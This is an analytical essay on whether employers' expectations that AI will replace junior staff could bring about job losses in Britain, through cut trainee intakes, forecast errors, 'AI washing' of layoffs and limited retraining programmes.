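Suppose a profession takes on 1,000 trainees a year, and half of them join employers that expect AI to replace juniors. If these employers cut their intake by 40%, from 500 to 300, the national intake falls by 20%, to 800, before AI has replaced anyone.

If the cut lasts three years and trainees need five years to become experienced, the shortage appears long after hiring has recovered:

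| Years | Trainees hired per year | Newly experienced staff per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 2029–2030 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2031–2033 | 1,000 | 800 |
| From 2034 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

By the end of 2033, the profession is short of 600 experienced people, which is only 2% if it would otherwise have had 30,000. But the gap is concentrated among those who finished training in the previous three years, so employers have 2,400 of them to choose from instead of 3,000.

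If employers stop training people and then run short of skilled workers, they could raise pay or buy AI to do the work. If they buy AI, it takes the jobs partly because employers stopped training people to do them. Executives who predicted in 2026 that AI would reduce employment would look right, and it would be hard to show that continuing to train people would have changed the result.

The effect on total employment would be much smaller than the effect on the profession. Most of the 600 people who missed out on training would find other work, perhaps at lower pay. If one in ten stayed out of work for years, national employment would be 60 people lower.

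### Are employers investing less in their workers?

Accenture found in 2024 that 37% of organisations had conducted a skills audit, a review of what their employees can do and how AI will affect them. By 2026, the share had fallen to 26%. The share of executives expecting job losses rose over the same period, which at first sight fits the argument that their expectations can bring about those losses.

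The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about five percentage points if the samples were random. The two samples are not fully comparable, but the change in firm size does not obviously explain the fall either. The 2026 sample had fewer small firms, which are probably the least likely to carry out formal audits, so that change alone should have raised the share.

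The fall is also suspicious because an organisation that had conducted an audit by 2024 has still conducted one in 2026, so the share should hardly fall among the same organisations. Either the organisations differed in some other way, executives ignored old audits, or the question changed. Accenture described the 2024 audits as covering both workers' skills and the effect of AI on them, but the 2026 audits as assessing AI's impact on roles. A company that had listed its employees' skills without examining each role might have counted in 2024 but not in 2026. The figures are therefore poor evidence that employers have lost interest in their workers.

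Accenture also found that only 30% of organisations were investing in retraining and redeploying people whose roles are at risk. Training in AI seems more common, since only 27% said they did not provide it at scale. Many employers may be teaching staff to use AI without preparing them for a different job.

Investment was also low before most of the rise in pessimism. In 2024, when only a third of executives expected AI to reduce national employment, Accenture found that 45% of organisations had increased their training in generative AI over the past year, and only 36% had a company-wide plan for how AI would reshape their workforce. Pessimism therefore can't be the main reason most employers lacked such a plan.

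A company that pays more tax on wages may cut its training budget and trainee posts whatever it thinks about AI, and those cuts would look much the same as cuts caused by pessimism about AI. The Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025) reports that employment growth had weakened sharply at firms that cut staff after the rise in employers' National Insurance. A Decision Maker Panel results summary shows that growth held steady at about 2.1% at firms that did not make such cuts.

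Accenture could test its argument more directly by checking whether the executives who expect national job losses are less likely than the others to fund retraining, since it already has the same executives' answers on both questions.

### Why the prediction might fail

Other employers can hire the people that pessimistic employers turn away. In the example, the cut leaves 200 would-be trainees a year without a place. If more optimistic employers take on 100 of them, the national intake falls by 10% instead of 20%. Those employers have good reason to hire, because they can choose from more applicants and may be able to pay less. There should be plenty of them, since most executives in Accenture's 2026 survey did not predict lower demand for entry-level workers.

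Rivals probably would not take on all 200 trainees, because each one needs supervision and may later leave for a company that stopped training. They also can't make up for the cut if most of them come to hold the same belief about AI.

Mistaken pessimism costs employers money, which should encourage them to correct it. *Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy* finds that firms earned lower profits when their forecasts for the economy were too pessimistic or too optimistic. But those mistakes became clear within a year or so, whereas an employer that is wrong about what AI will do by 2036 may not find out until its experienced staff start to retire.

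Expecting disruption can also lead employers to train more. In the British Chambers of Commerce survey, firms planning AI training were more likely than others to expect job cuts, the opposite of what Accenture's argument implies. But training does little for workers who lose their jobs if firms train only the people they intend to keep.

Workers can prepare too. In Accenture's 2026 survey, 54% of employees expected to reskill in response to AI. This is only an intention, and some workers can act on it more easily than others. In 2024, Accenture found that more than 60% of organisations in London had increased training in generative AI skills, compared with 40% elsewhere. Workers outside London were also less likely to say they would consider reskilling.

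### How well do executives forecast?

If executives are good at predicting the effects of AI, those who cut back early may be responding to losses that would have come anyway. Their forecasts are more dangerous if they are often wrong, because acting on them could cause losses that would not otherwise have happened.

Researchers have a good way to test executives' forecasts for their own firms. Altig, Barrero and colleagues (2022), in *Surveying business uncertainty*, describe an American survey in which executives choose five possible outcomes for the next year and give each one a probability. An executive might say:

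| Change in headcount | Probability |
|---|---|
| −10% | 10% |
| −4% | 20% |
| 0% | 40% |
| +3% | 20% |
| +8% | 10% |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding up the results gives an average forecast of −0.4%. The spread of the outcomes shows how unsure the executive is. A year later, researchers can compare the forecast with the actual change.

The Bank of England uses the same method in its Decision Maker Panel. In *The Decision Maker Panel*, Bunn, Bloom and colleagues (2024) found a strong correlation between the employment growth that British firms expected and the growth they reported a year later. Executives who were less sure of their forecasts made larger errors, so they had some sense of how accurate they would be. The average forecast across firms was also fairly accurate, but much less so during large shocks such as the pandemic.

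Bunn and colleagues exclude from this record any forecast that a firm's employment will rise or fall by more than half, because many extreme answers are mistakes. Some of the researchers who evaluated the panel also run it, although they did compare its results with official statistics.

Managers also tend to be too confident. Bloom and Davis found that managers of American plants gave much too narrow a range when forecasting sales growth. For example, a manager might be almost certain that sales will grow by 1% to 5% when a fall of 10% is quite possible. If executives are as overconfident about AI, they may make cuts that are hard to reverse when it would be safer to wait.

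Executives' accuracy in forecasting their own firms' headcount a year ahead is weak evidence that they can predict national employment in 2036. AI could also be the kind of large shock that makes even their short-term forecasts unreliable.

In early 2025, British executives told the Decision Maker Panel that they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.8% over three years. At a steady pace, the cut would have reached about 0.2% by the following winter. Executives then estimated that AI had cut employment by 0.14% over the whole of the previous three years. The cuts seem to have been running slightly behind the forecast, but this early check is rough and inconclusive, and most of the cuts could still come in the third year.

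The other check uses the CIPD's autumn 2025 survey, in which 17% of employers expected AI to reduce their headcount within a year. A year later, ONS figures implied that about 2% of businesses with ten or more staff had cut headcount because of AI, which makes the employers look far too pessimistic. But in the King's College London survey, 22% of employers said AI had led them to make roles redundant or reduce hiring, which makes the 17% look about right. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so comparing them can't establish which impression is correct.

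Employers' past forecasts about robots or office software would be a better guide than their ordinary staffing forecasts, but researchers seem to have rarely checked whether the forecasts about technology came true.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

Suppose three companies each dismiss 100 customer service staff and mention AI in the announcement. The first already has AI answering its calls. The second expects to have it next year. The third has lost its largest client and would have made the cuts anyway. A count of announcements would attribute all 300 job losses to AI, but AI has replaced only the first company's 100 workers. Only the second company fits the self-fulfilling argument, because it cut jobs on the expectation that AI would replace them.

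Many companies seem to be cutting staff without waiting for AI to replace them. The research company Gartner surveyed 350 executives at businesses with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. As Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune, 80% said their companies had reduced their workforce, many regardless of how far they had adopted AI. The reductions did not correlate with higher returns. Some companies may have acted on what they expect AI to do, while others may have wanted to save money.

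According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman uses the term "AI washing" for blaming AI for layoffs that might have happened anyway. Companies have a motive to do this, because investors would rather hear that AI has made a business more efficient than that it hired too many people. Altman has a motive too, since his company sells AI and would prefer that people not blame AI for unemployment.

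AI washing could help bring about the predicted job losses. An executive who reads that a competitor has replaced 100 people with AI may decide that she can do the same, even though the competitor actually cut the jobs because it had lost a client. If she then cuts jobs and attributes the cuts to AI, she adds to the evidence that persuades other executives.

Some organisations that cut jobs expecting savings from AI later had to rehire. HRTech Edge's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports research by Orgvue that put the share at 32%. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it benefits if companies worry that they are planning badly.

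The 32% is a share of organisations and doesn't measure how many jobs came back. If 100 organisations each cut 50 jobs and 32 of them rehire ten people each, they restore 320 of the 5,000 jobs, or about 6%. If those 32 reverse their cuts completely, they restore 1,600 jobs, or 32%. Even a complete reversal may not help the people who were dismissed, because many will have found other jobs or left the workforce by then.

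Layoffs can also make AI less useful to the companies that make them. Writing in Fortune (2026), a researcher described an analysis of millions of employee reviews and hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements. It found that job cuts made employees more negative about AI, and that employees' attitude to AI was one of the strongest predictors of how productive a firm was with it. The researcher concluded that layoffs justified by AI cancel out the expected productivity gain.

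If so, companies that cut jobs too early could miss the productivity gains that might have created work elsewhere. But the direction of cause is hard to establish, because companies in trouble are more likely to lay people off, and their employees probably have other reasons to be unhappy.

### What has Britain done about retraining?

The British government has announced several new measures since Accenture published its report in April 2026. Many of them help people use AI in their current jobs, which is useful to an accountant whose firm is adopting AI but much less useful to a claims handler who needs a new occupation.

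The largest training programme, AI Skills Boost, began before Accenture's report and aims to reach 10 million workers by 2030. According to Workplace Journal's *Government expands AI training programme to upskill 10 million workers*, its courses cover tasks such as drafting text and can take less than 20 minutes. The programme delivered a million courses between June 2025 and January 2026. At that rate, it would deliver about 9.5 million courses by the end of 2030, although some people will take more than one. The target looks achievable largely because the courses are so short.

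In July 2026, the Conservative MP Helen Whately asked how the government was training job coaches to support workers at risk of losing their jobs to AI. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026), that displaced workers would get help from work coaches, the advisers who support people claiming benefits, and that the coaches' training covers the growing use of AI. It also mentioned £187 million for digital and AI learning, and a scheme that combines training with work experience for people who want to change career.

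Much of this help comes after people have lost their jobs. The funding is also small for a problem of this size. The full £187 million would come to less than £19 for each of the 10 million people the government wants to reach.

The newer measures include:

- **Help for businesses.** A £200 million fund will help businesses train staff and adopt AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026).
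- **Plans for industries.** The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) contain independent recommendations for adopting AI in important industries with a "pro-worker approach".
- **Routes into technology jobs.** The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan* (2026) aims to open more of these, especially for young people.
- **Local projects.** In Barnsley, four projects will share over £800,000 to teach AI skills to groups such as care workers and builders, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026). Two other schemes there will help residents use AI to apply for jobs and prepare for interviews, as described in the Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026).

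In October the government also announced a wider AI package. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the package aims to spread the opportunities of AI across the country, help British AI companies grow and protect the country from threats.

Many larger employers are also retraining staff, but like most of the government's courses, this training mainly prepares people to work with AI. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026), a report for the Learning and Work Institute, finds that the workforce still lacks the skills to make full use of the technology and puts the potential productivity gain at up to £80 billion by 2035.

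There is little evidence yet that any of these measures help people who lose their jobs to AI. The figures for AI Skills Boost count courses, and someone can finish a course without getting a job or keeping the one she has. Counting the people who find work afterwards could also mislead, because some would have found it anyway. If 60 out of 100 displaced workers find a job within six months of a course, and 55 out of 100 similar workers find one without it, the course has helped only five.
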